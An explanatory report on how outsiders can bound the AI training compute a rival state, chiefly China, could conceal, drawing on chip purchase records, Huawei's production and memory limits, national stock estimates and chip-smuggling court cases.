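# Bounding how much AI capability a rival state could conceal

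## What it means to bound a rival's hidden AI capability

Bounding a rival's hidden AI capability means estimating, from outside, the strongest AI that the rival state could have built in secret. Governments want this estimate because AI has military and intelligence uses, so a rival's secret lead could be dangerous. If states ever agree to slow AI development, each will also want to know that the others have no secret program.

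Outsiders cannot inspect a model that its owner keeps private, and the model is a file small enough to fit on a handful of disks. But they can see some of what it took to make it, such as thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them, enough power to run them, and skilled researchers. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls computing power "a crucial, observable input" to AI development and wants US intelligence agencies to track foreign stocks of it much as they track fissile material.

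In practice the two states are nearly always the United States and China. The strongest models come from American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax, while Huawei designs China's leading domestic AI chips. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, and of the machines used to make such chips. It has revised these rules several times. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the controls as an attempt to raise the cost of entry until improvised workarounds fail, rather than to achieve a perfect embargo.

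Most published estimates are therefore outsiders' estimates of China. The same reasoning applies equally to Chinese estimates of American companies, since Chinese analysts cannot see inside them either.

### From chips to training compute

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. A training run is the long calculation that turns data into a model, and its compute is a product of four quantities:

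**training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of time usefully employed × length of the run**

The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that has become the field's standard reference chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A cluster of 100,000 could in theory perform 10²⁰ a second, but it never reaches that rate because chips break down and sit idle waiting for data or for one another. If 35% of the capacity does useful work, the cluster performs 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Over a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). A LessWrong discussion, *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, does the same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with 40% utilization over three months and also gets 3 × 10²⁶.

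Because the formula multiplies its terms, a state can make up for a shortage of one with more of another. About 33,000 chips running for 300 days do the same work as 100,000 running for 100. Developers already train for longer to get more compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. A patient state could train for even longer in a hidden project, but its methods would be most of a year old by the time it finished.

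FLOP totals depend on the numerical precision assumed, because chips calculate faster on less precise numbers. An H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8 bits, about twice its 16-bit speed, so the same run on the same chips can be recorded as 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16 bits or 6 × 10²⁶ at 8 bits. The FLOP totals calculated in this report assume 16-bit arithmetic, but chip counts usually assume 8-bit. Analysts express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total speed. This report follows the usual convention of measuring that speed at 8 bits.

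The choice between 8-bit and 16-bit precision barely affects the count for older chips, since most of them, like the H100, double their speed at 8 bits. Newer chips can gain more. Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of undisclosed training compute on LessWrong, puts the gain for Nvidia's Rubin chips at 4.4 times in a reply under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. A Rubin chip is thus worth 2.2 times as many H100e at 8 bits as at 16. Harithas finds that the leading American developers' chips exceed a Chinese national target about thirtyfold. He rates the H100 at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, Nvidia's peak figure for 8-bit work with a trick that skips zeros, but gives no precision for the Chinese target, so the ratio could be badly off.

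Physical compute does not settle how good the model will be. Two developers can spend the same FLOP and get very different results because one has better methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, relative to some reference method that counts as 1. Hence:

**effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency**

Nesov supposes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed later in 2026 triple effective compute. A model as good as Fable 5.0 would then take 10²⁶ FLOP, or 100 days on 33,000 H100s instead of 100,000.

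Many improvements in algorithmic efficiency help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, might multiply efficiency by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵. A state with fewer chips could then copy its rival's methods exactly and still gain less from them. Researchers have measured efficiency rising several-fold a year, but these gains require no new buildings and leave no customs records.

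### How much compute a frontier model takes

A frontier training run is one meant to produce a model that matches or beats the strongest existing ones. Its size determines how much a covert project would have to hide, and published figures for that size have diverged in 2026.

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Its summary of key findings lists xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites a later New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

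On December 4, 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often much less. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. backslashN notes that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. The largest Claude models could still have used more, which Nesov thinks likely.

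| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for 100 days at 35% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 33,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (Nesov's supposition) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 165,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ | about 330,000 |

All but the Anthropic figure are outside estimates, which can be far off. Epoch AI labels an entry in its database "Confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "Likely" within 10 and "Speculative" within 30. Nesov had guessed that earlier Claude Opus models took 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, but cut that to about 25,000 after the disclosure. If close observers can be off by a factor of two about an American company that sells its models to the public, estimates for a secret Chinese company are unlikely to be more accurate.

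The low figures matter here because a small run is easier to hide. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan argues that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities turn out to need, and his own numbers still put a model at Fable 5.2's level above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan adds that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers use so much of it outside the final run. Anthropic's small runs may depend on a very large amount of experimentation that a covert project would have to match, steal or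 do without.

### Four distinctions

A floor is the least capability a rival must have, which outsiders can establish by testing its released models. An upper bound is the most capability it could have, given the evidence. IFP's estimate that Chinese models lag the frontier by around eight months describes floors. Treating a floor as a limit can be misleading. For example, Kaplan published scores, reproduced by 机器之心, in which an internal Anthropic model from September 2026 beat the best Claude model on sale in early December. A Chinese analyst who judged Anthropic's capability by its public models would have underestimated it for months.

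A country's total stock of AI chips gives only a very loose upper bound on the compute available to a single project. Harithas projected that the United States would have three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, but argued that this ratio was the wrong measure because China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to keep up. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, for all purposes, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half. A state with a million H100s could in principle put them all into one 100-day run and reach 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It would have to take the chips away from every other user in the country, including chatbots, banks and research institutes, and outsiders would probably notice.

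A state needs compute to train a model, to run the experiments behind it, and to run the finished model. Published "training compute" figures usually cover only the final training run. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 had, but probably more in total once experiments are included, because the company's research spending on compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. So a state with enough chips for one frontier run may not have enough to discover how to do it well. Running the finished model for many users or automated agents takes further compute and depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, so in November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that compares chips for this work on more than raw speed. A rival could have an excellent secret model but be able to run only a modest number of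 copies.

**Hiding a site and hiding its use.** Harithas suggests that China could put large clusters inside aluminum smelters or industrial parks near big hydroelectric dams, where the power draw would look normal, and that the United States might learn of major advances one to two years late. He gives no example of such a site, so this is speculation. A rival may not need to hide the site at all. Epoch AI estimates that the data center Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 5% of a site that size. The owner could do the run among ordinary commercial jobs, and the site would look the same in a satellite photograph.

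The remedies also differ. For known sites, IFP lists meters that record power draw and spot checks that re-run a sample of the computations. Both require the owner's consent, and IFP calls neither mature. For undeclared sites, it relies on intelligence agencies.

### Why a bound is a probability

Nobody knows any term of the formula exactly, so an honest upper bound comes with a probability. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival's secret run used between 50,000 and 200,000 H100s, at 25% to 49% utilization, for 50 to 200 days, and holds each range with 90% confidence. The middle of the ranges gives the familiar 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Multiplying the three highest values gives 1.7 × 10²⁷. But all three are unlikely to be high together. If the errors are independent, and as likely to run a given factor high as low, the product has a 95% chance of lying below about 8.5 × 10²⁶, and only about one chance in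 300 of passing 1.7 × 10²⁷. Both numbers are upper bounds. They differ in how much risk the analyst is willing to leave uncovered. (Independence flatters the analyst a little, since a state determined to catch up would probably find more chips and also run them longer.)

If the analyst also knows the rival's algorithmic efficiency only to within a factor of three either way, the 95% bound on effective compute rises to about 1.4 × 10²⁷, measured in terms of the reference methods. Counting chips more carefully won't reduce the uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency.

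A search that finds nothing should lower an analyst's belief in a hidden cluster only to the extent that the search was likely to find one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival has a hidden cluster of a certain size, and a satellite search finds nothing. If the search had a 70% chance of finding such a cluster, the analyst's estimate should fall to about 7%. If it had only a 10% chance, perhaps because the chips could be inside an old factory, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

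A second search that also finds nothing helps only if it could have found a cluster that the first one missed. If it has another, independent 70% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the probability that one exists drops from 7% to about 2%. If both searches look for new cooling equipment on roofs, and the rival has put its cluster in a building that already had plenty, the second one adds nothing and the probability stays at 7%.

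## Chip records: what a state has bought and made

A hidden cluster still needs chips, and only a few companies can make good ones. Analysts can therefore add up every AI chip the state could have obtained. A country can buy chips legally, make them, smuggle them in, or rent them in data centers abroad. Legal purchases and domestic production leave commercial records, but smuggling and renting leave few and account for most of the uncertainty in any total.

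### Legal purchases

Legal imports are the easiest part to count. Nearly all came from Nvidia and a few from AMD, and both companies report their revenue to shareholders. After export rules barred Nvidia from selling its standard chips in China, it designed slower versions for that market, so sales of those models are in effect sales to China.

Aqib Zakaria tallied the purchases in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, mostly from Epoch AI's data. His figures run to about the end of 2025.

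| Chip | Sold to China | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020–2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 2022–2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2022–2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2023–2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 2020–2025 | 36,000 | 22,000 |

The total is about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of the uncertainty is about the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide and analysts have to guess China's share.

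The H800 matters most for training. It had the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links between chips, and the US government banned it after a year. By then Chinese customers had bought 116,000. Running for 100 days at 35% utilization, those chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than Nesov assumed for Claude Fable 5.0. They are spread among many companies, but a government that gathered them could attempt a frontier training run without smuggling any chips.

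In 2026 the legal trade resumed with a stronger chip, the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory. Washington eased its licensing policy in January and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Each could buy up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

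The latest figures come from Nvidia's November earnings call, covered in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Interim chief executive Colette Kress said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25 and had now stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, though Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that Washington had issued new export rules the day before. AsiaOne also repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, had withheld approval for large imports.

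The revenue figure allows a rough check on the chip counts. If an H200 costs about $30,000 (Epoch AI puts Nvidia's newer B300 at roughly $40,000), $2.4 billion buys 80,000 of them. That is consistent with reports of several companies receiving about 10,000 each, but not with the reported stock of 600,000 in Hong Kong, which would have cost $18 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales to China or the report of the Hong Kong stock is wrong.

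An upper bound should include the Hong Kong chips until someone settles the matter. They would amount to 600,000 H100e, more than all the legal purchases in the table, and only the lack of Beijing's permission keeps them off the mainland. They also show how quickly a careful count can go out of date, since Reuters reported them only four months after Kessler's statement. The seller's own forecasts can miss sales too. In August Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the quarter assumed no data-center computing revenue from China, and then it made the $2.4 billion in sales.

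### Huawei's dies

Domestic production is harder to count. Huawei supplies more than three quarters of it by Zakaria's figures, and outsiders have to estimate how many Ascend AI chips it ships, mainly by counting parts.

An AI chip consists of one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, packaged together with memory. Most use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another so that data can move in and out very fast. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. The older 910B has one die and four stacks. So for the 910C:

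**finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)**

Packaging yield is the share of chips that survive assembly. The scarcer part limits how many chips can be assembled, and any surplus of the other part goes unused.

Many of Huawei's dies came from Taiwan. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, is barred from making advanced chips for Huawei, but it made large numbers of dies for Sophgo, another Chinese firm, and analysts who took Huawei's chips apart found the same dies inside. According to Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, TSMC then stopped shipments to Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. TSMC maintains that it followed the rules.

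Estimates of how many dies got through differ. US officials told CSIS that the number was more than 2 million, enough for a million 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number at more than 2.9 million, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. The difference amounts to about 340,000 H100e. Either way, the supply was a one-off, and SemiAnalysis expected it to run out around mid-2026.

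Since then Huawei has had to depend on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and many of its dies are defective. Blablová and Rahman cite yields below 50%, against 90% at TSMC. In May 2025 the bank Mizuho put the yield of the 910C at around 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

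Yield falls exponentially as a die gets bigger, because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect:

**yield = e^(−defect density × die area)**

Epoch AI uses a phone chip to illustrate how yield falls as dies get larger. If SMIC makes a 137 mm² phone die at a 70% yield, the same defect density would give a yield of only 12% for an 800 mm² AI die. Huawei's design for 2026, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 mm² instead of the 910C's two of about 665 mm². At the defect density Epoch AI assumes, the smaller dies raise the yield from 18% to 35%. About 1.7 times as many also fit on each silicon wafer, so each wafer gives more than three times as many working dies. An analyst who knew how many wafers SMIC was processing but missed the new design would have set the upper limit on chips at less than a third of the correct figure.

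These uncertainties show in the totals. For 2024, Blablová and Rahman cite reports that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say that figure is far off and put the year's shipments at 507,000 Ascends. For 2025 they estimate 805,000, Epoch AI estimates 800,000 and Mizuho 700,000, against a reported Huawei target of 400,000. Zakaria uses Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* dataset to arrive at about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in all, equivalent to 202,000 and 499,000 H100s. The agreement between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis is weak evidence that either is right. Epoch AI states in its methodology that it builds its Huawei volumes from third-party analysts' estimates, though it derives its Nvidia volumes from Nvidia's revenue. If SemiAnalysis has made a mistake about Huawei, that mistake may well have passed into Epoch AI's figures and from there into Zakaria's.

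### High-bandwidth memory as the limit

By 2025, memory had replaced dies as the scarce component of Huawei's AI chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei could find memory for. Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On December 2, 2024, the US government announced that it would restrict HBM sales to China from the end of that month. Chinese buyers had anticipated this and bought 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, including 7 million in the month between announcement and enforcement.

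This makes the stockpile a good basis for a bound, because an analyst can work out how much is left. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei's finished chips contained about 6.1 million stacks, which at an 80% packaging yield means it had consumed 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield. If Huawei had received the whole stockpile, the remainder would be enough for 540,000. The bound on the cumulative total is firmer than the bound for any one year, because Huawei can save the eight stacks each 910C needs and use them later.

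In September 2025 Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei could not make a million Ascend AI chips in 2026 without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They judged slower kinds of memory unsuitable for the leading language models.

Huawei used slower memory anyway. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. Half of them are Ascend 950PRs, which use no conventional HBM. The H100e figures in the table below are based on each chip's speed and add up to slightly less than Epoch AI's total of 880,000.

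| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

SemiAnalysis was roughly right about Chinese HBM but wrong about the number of chips. A limit on one component limits the number of chips only as long as the rival can't design around it. Huawei's workaround, the 950PR, moves data half as fast as the 910C. Huawei designed it mainly to process users' prompts when running a model, so it would be a poor choice for a hidden training run.

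The row for Chinese HBM is the most sensitive to assumptions. Epoch AI takes SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM, 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 in 2026. It then treats each figure as a year-end rate and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. These two choices cut the estimate of how many 950DTs Huawei could make from Chinese HBM in 2026 by a factor of four, from nearly a million to 240,000.

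More recent evidence suggests that Chinese HBM is still scarce. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) relays a Reuters report that in two months Huawei had raised the quoted price of the 950DT by 20% to 50%, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,000). Epoch AI had assumed about $20,000. Sellers can raise prices that fast only when buyers have few alternatives, so the increase supports the case for a shortage without relying on wafer counts. On November 25, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese memory maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not named the manufacturer. Either CXMT and XMC are supplying more than is publicly known, or Huawei has another source that Epoch AI's model omits. This uncertainty weakens any bound on Chinese chip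 production that depends on a complete list of suppliers.

### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, compared with about 23 million from Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the gap at about 25 times, because Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each with a seventh of the performance. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, it would produce only 6% as much computing power as Nvidia.

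The number of chips produced is a poor measure of growth in computing power. Huawei's output rose by almost 90% in units from 2025 to 2026 but by only about 60% in H100 equivalents (H100e), because each Ascend 950 counts for about half an H100, while the older 910C counts for about three quarters.

The ratio is strong evidence against a secret Chinese program on the scale of the whole American industry, but much weaker evidence against a single hidden run. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would take up about 11% of Huawei's 2026 output, and the 33,000 H100s that are enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up 4%.

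For now, software is a bigger obstacle to training on Ascends than the number of chips available. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the run still failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. As of mid-2025, according to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei's published training runs had used only several thousand chips each. A covert project that could choose first from the country's hardware would probably take the H800s and smuggled Nvidia chips, and leave the Ascends for running public AI services.

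### Two estimates of the whole stock

Zakaria adds the chips that China smuggled or rents to those it bought and made:

| Source | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

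The total's range runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. As with the multiplied ranges earlier, the four estimates are unlikely to all be too low at once. If their errors were independent, the 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. But some of the errors are probably linked, because a shortage of one kind of chip makes companies look harder for another. For example, Zakaria thinks the American ban on the H20 in 2025 encouraged smuggling.

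The next day ChinaTalk published an estimate by Nick Corvino based on the work that China's chips do. He estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so these uses require the equivalent of 431,000 H100s. For training, he starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, multiplies by 1.5 because he suspects underreporting, and scales up to all the country's developers, which gives 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year. A training chip that works four months a year at 80% utilization supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 of them for training.

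Together these add up to about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino treats as the minimum needed for the visible work. He then supposes that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, with the rest in transit, newly installed, idle or in reserve. Dividing by 20% gives a total stock of about 2.8 million H100e.

Zakaria and Corvino compared notes only after finishing, so neither adjusted his figure to match the other's. (Corvino quotes Zakaria's total as 2.7 million, but the published figure is 2.8 million.) Corvino warns that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. There is good reason to take this seriously, because his answer depends heavily on the 20% figure. It would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%, and he considers that whole range plausible. Almost any total Zakaria could have reached would have fallen within it.

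Corvino's method also seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already allows for serving chips that wait for users and training chips that sit unused for eight months of the year, and his 20% also covers idle chips, including training hardware between runs. The work itself would occupy about 271,000 H100e on average, 237,000 for users and 34,000 for training. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half his published figure. He also defines the fleet as every chip that China has purchased, whereas more than a third of Zakaria's total is chips that Chinese companies only rent. Without them, Zakaria's figure is 1.8 million. The two estimates are still within a factor of two, but the exact match is a coincidence.

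Counting workloads is also a limited way to bound what a state is hiding, because it includes only work that outsiders know about or can guess. Corvino notes that military use leaves essentially no public trace. His method therefore gives a lower bound on China's chips but no upper bound. If he is right that only a fifth of the fleet is busy, more than 2 million H100e have no known work at any given moment, and a secret project using 100,000 of them would look to outsiders like slightly lower utilization.

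### The 6,000-fold claim

In April 2026 a South China Morning Post report, reprinted in The Star as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), suggested that China might have a "dark pool" of compute thousands of times larger than public sources show. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had announced 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power, where an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second. To get its estimate, the report compared that number with the total for China's machines on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, which was about 0.3 exaflops.

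The two numbers are not directly comparable, as The Star acknowledges. The Top500 counts 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need. It includes only machines whose owners choose to enter them, and Chinese institutions have stopped entering their best machines. The ministry counts faster, less precise arithmetic across the country's AI data centers. The Star puts the ministry's total at 120 to 230 exaflops by the Top500's standard.

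Correcting for precision still leaves a ratio of several hundred, because the ratio compares a national total with a voluntary list of supercomputers. The same comparison would make the United States look just as secretive. Nvidia's output for 2026 alone has thousands of times the computing speed of El Capitan, the American machine at the top of the list.

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an earlier official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. If the ministry used the same precision in 2026, its figure of 1,882 exaflops is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s. That is within about 5% of Zakaria's count of 1.8 million for the chips physically in China, which excludes rented ones. The announcement would therefore not imply a hidden stock thousands of times larger than expected, although it seemed to.

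The close agreement is partly luck, because the dates differ by some months and outsiders don't know exactly which machines the ministry counts. The official figure's growth deserves more attention than its size. It rose by almost 1,100 exaflops in less than a year, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s and more than Huawei's whole output for 2026. The ministry may have widened its definition, or China may be acquiring chips faster than outsiders think.

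### What keeps the bound tight and what would loosen it

The chips that China has legally bought or made should total about 2.3 million H100e by the end of 2026. This adds Huawei's 880,000 for 2026 and perhaps 80,000 H200s to Zakaria's figure of 1.36 million for bought and made chips combined. The 2026 output of other Chinese chipmakers and the H200s in Hong Kong would raise the total.

Analysts can get this close because few companies are involved. One foundry in Taiwan and one in China have made nearly all of Huawei's dies, and until recently almost all its HBM came from Korea. Some of these companies and their distributors publish revenue every month or quarter, so a large diversion tends to show up in the figures. Epoch AI estimates the flow of smuggled HBM from unexplained jumps in the sales of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, but calls the result highly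 speculative. Finding a diversion does not reverse it, and Huawei already had the TSMC dies by the time outsiders identified them.

The bound would loosen if production moved to factories that outsiders know less about. Huawei is building its own network of factories, much of which operates through shell companies. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. They cite reports suggesting that these factories could together outproduce SMIC. Analysts can still track the equipment because Huawei has to buy most of it from a handful of foreign suppliers, but tracking it becomes harder as Chinese toolmakers improve.

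More memory could raise China's chip output faster. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of its existing wafer capacity, once it installs the equipment to convert its ordinary production lines. They estimated that without the memory shortage Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, or about 3.8 million H100e, which is more than Zakaria's estimate of China's total stock. Epoch AI expects a slower conversion. Even in its optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China devotes 600,000 wafers a month to HBM, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e that year, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. A state producing that much could set aside 100,000 H100e, less than 1% of a year's output, for a secret project.

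## Court cases and market reports: smuggled and rented chips

Nvidia's accounts don't distinguish chips that will be smuggled from ordinary sales. Customers with billing addresses in Singapore account for about 22% of the company's revenue, but more than 99% of the hardware they pay for is shipped elsewhere, according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the Chinese magazine Caijing. Analysts estimating how many chips reach China illegally therefore have to rely on criminal cases, leaked documents and what black-market dealers tell reporters.

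The most thorough estimate of chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips have to leave the legal supply chain and then be sold in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total separately from each of these two stages.

### Counting from criminal cases

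Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to list 12 alleged cases of diversion, the redirection of export-controlled chips from their declared buyer to a forbidden one. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100e) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) make up about nine-tenths of the H100e total.

US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment traces only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025, but prosecutors add that the front company could not have stored or used most of what it bought. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm, and Grunewald (2026) argues in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts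 of data center capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers was diverted.

The evidence in the Megaspeed case is weaker. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia servers to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI assumes that anywhere between none and all of the roughly 50,000 missing chips went to China.

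The estimate then follows from a short formula:

**smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate**

The middle of Epoch AI's ranges is 106,000 H100e for Supermicro, 55,000 for Megaspeed and 28,000 for the other ten cases, or 189,000 in all. Epoch AI subtracts about 20% because some reports will be wrong, which leaves 151,000. Its median detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light, is about 25%, so the total is roughly 600,000. Epoch AI's own figure is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times and draws each uncertain number at random from its range.

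### The detection rate

Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI used detection rates for other crimes, chiefly tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that smuggling should be easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments.

Epoch AI gives the 90% range for this rate as 10% to 80% in the body of its report and as 10% to 60% in a note. The discrepancy doesn't affect the upper bound on the total, which depends on the low end of the range. With 151,000 H100e of credible cases, a rate of 80% implies a total of about 190,000 and a rate of 60% about 250,000, while a rate of 10% implies 1.5 million. The low end also has the least evidence behind it. A state's intelligence service buying chips for a secret program would probably be harder to catch than tax evaders and fraudsters, who are private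 offenders.

Two developments since April bear on the estimate above in opposite directions. After visiting more Megaspeed warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the company's chips, though it did not say how many it found there. If that is right, the estimate drops from about 600,000 H100e to 430,000. However, Nvidia has an interest in the answer, and Grunewald notes that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia claimed to have visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, but the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of the company, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

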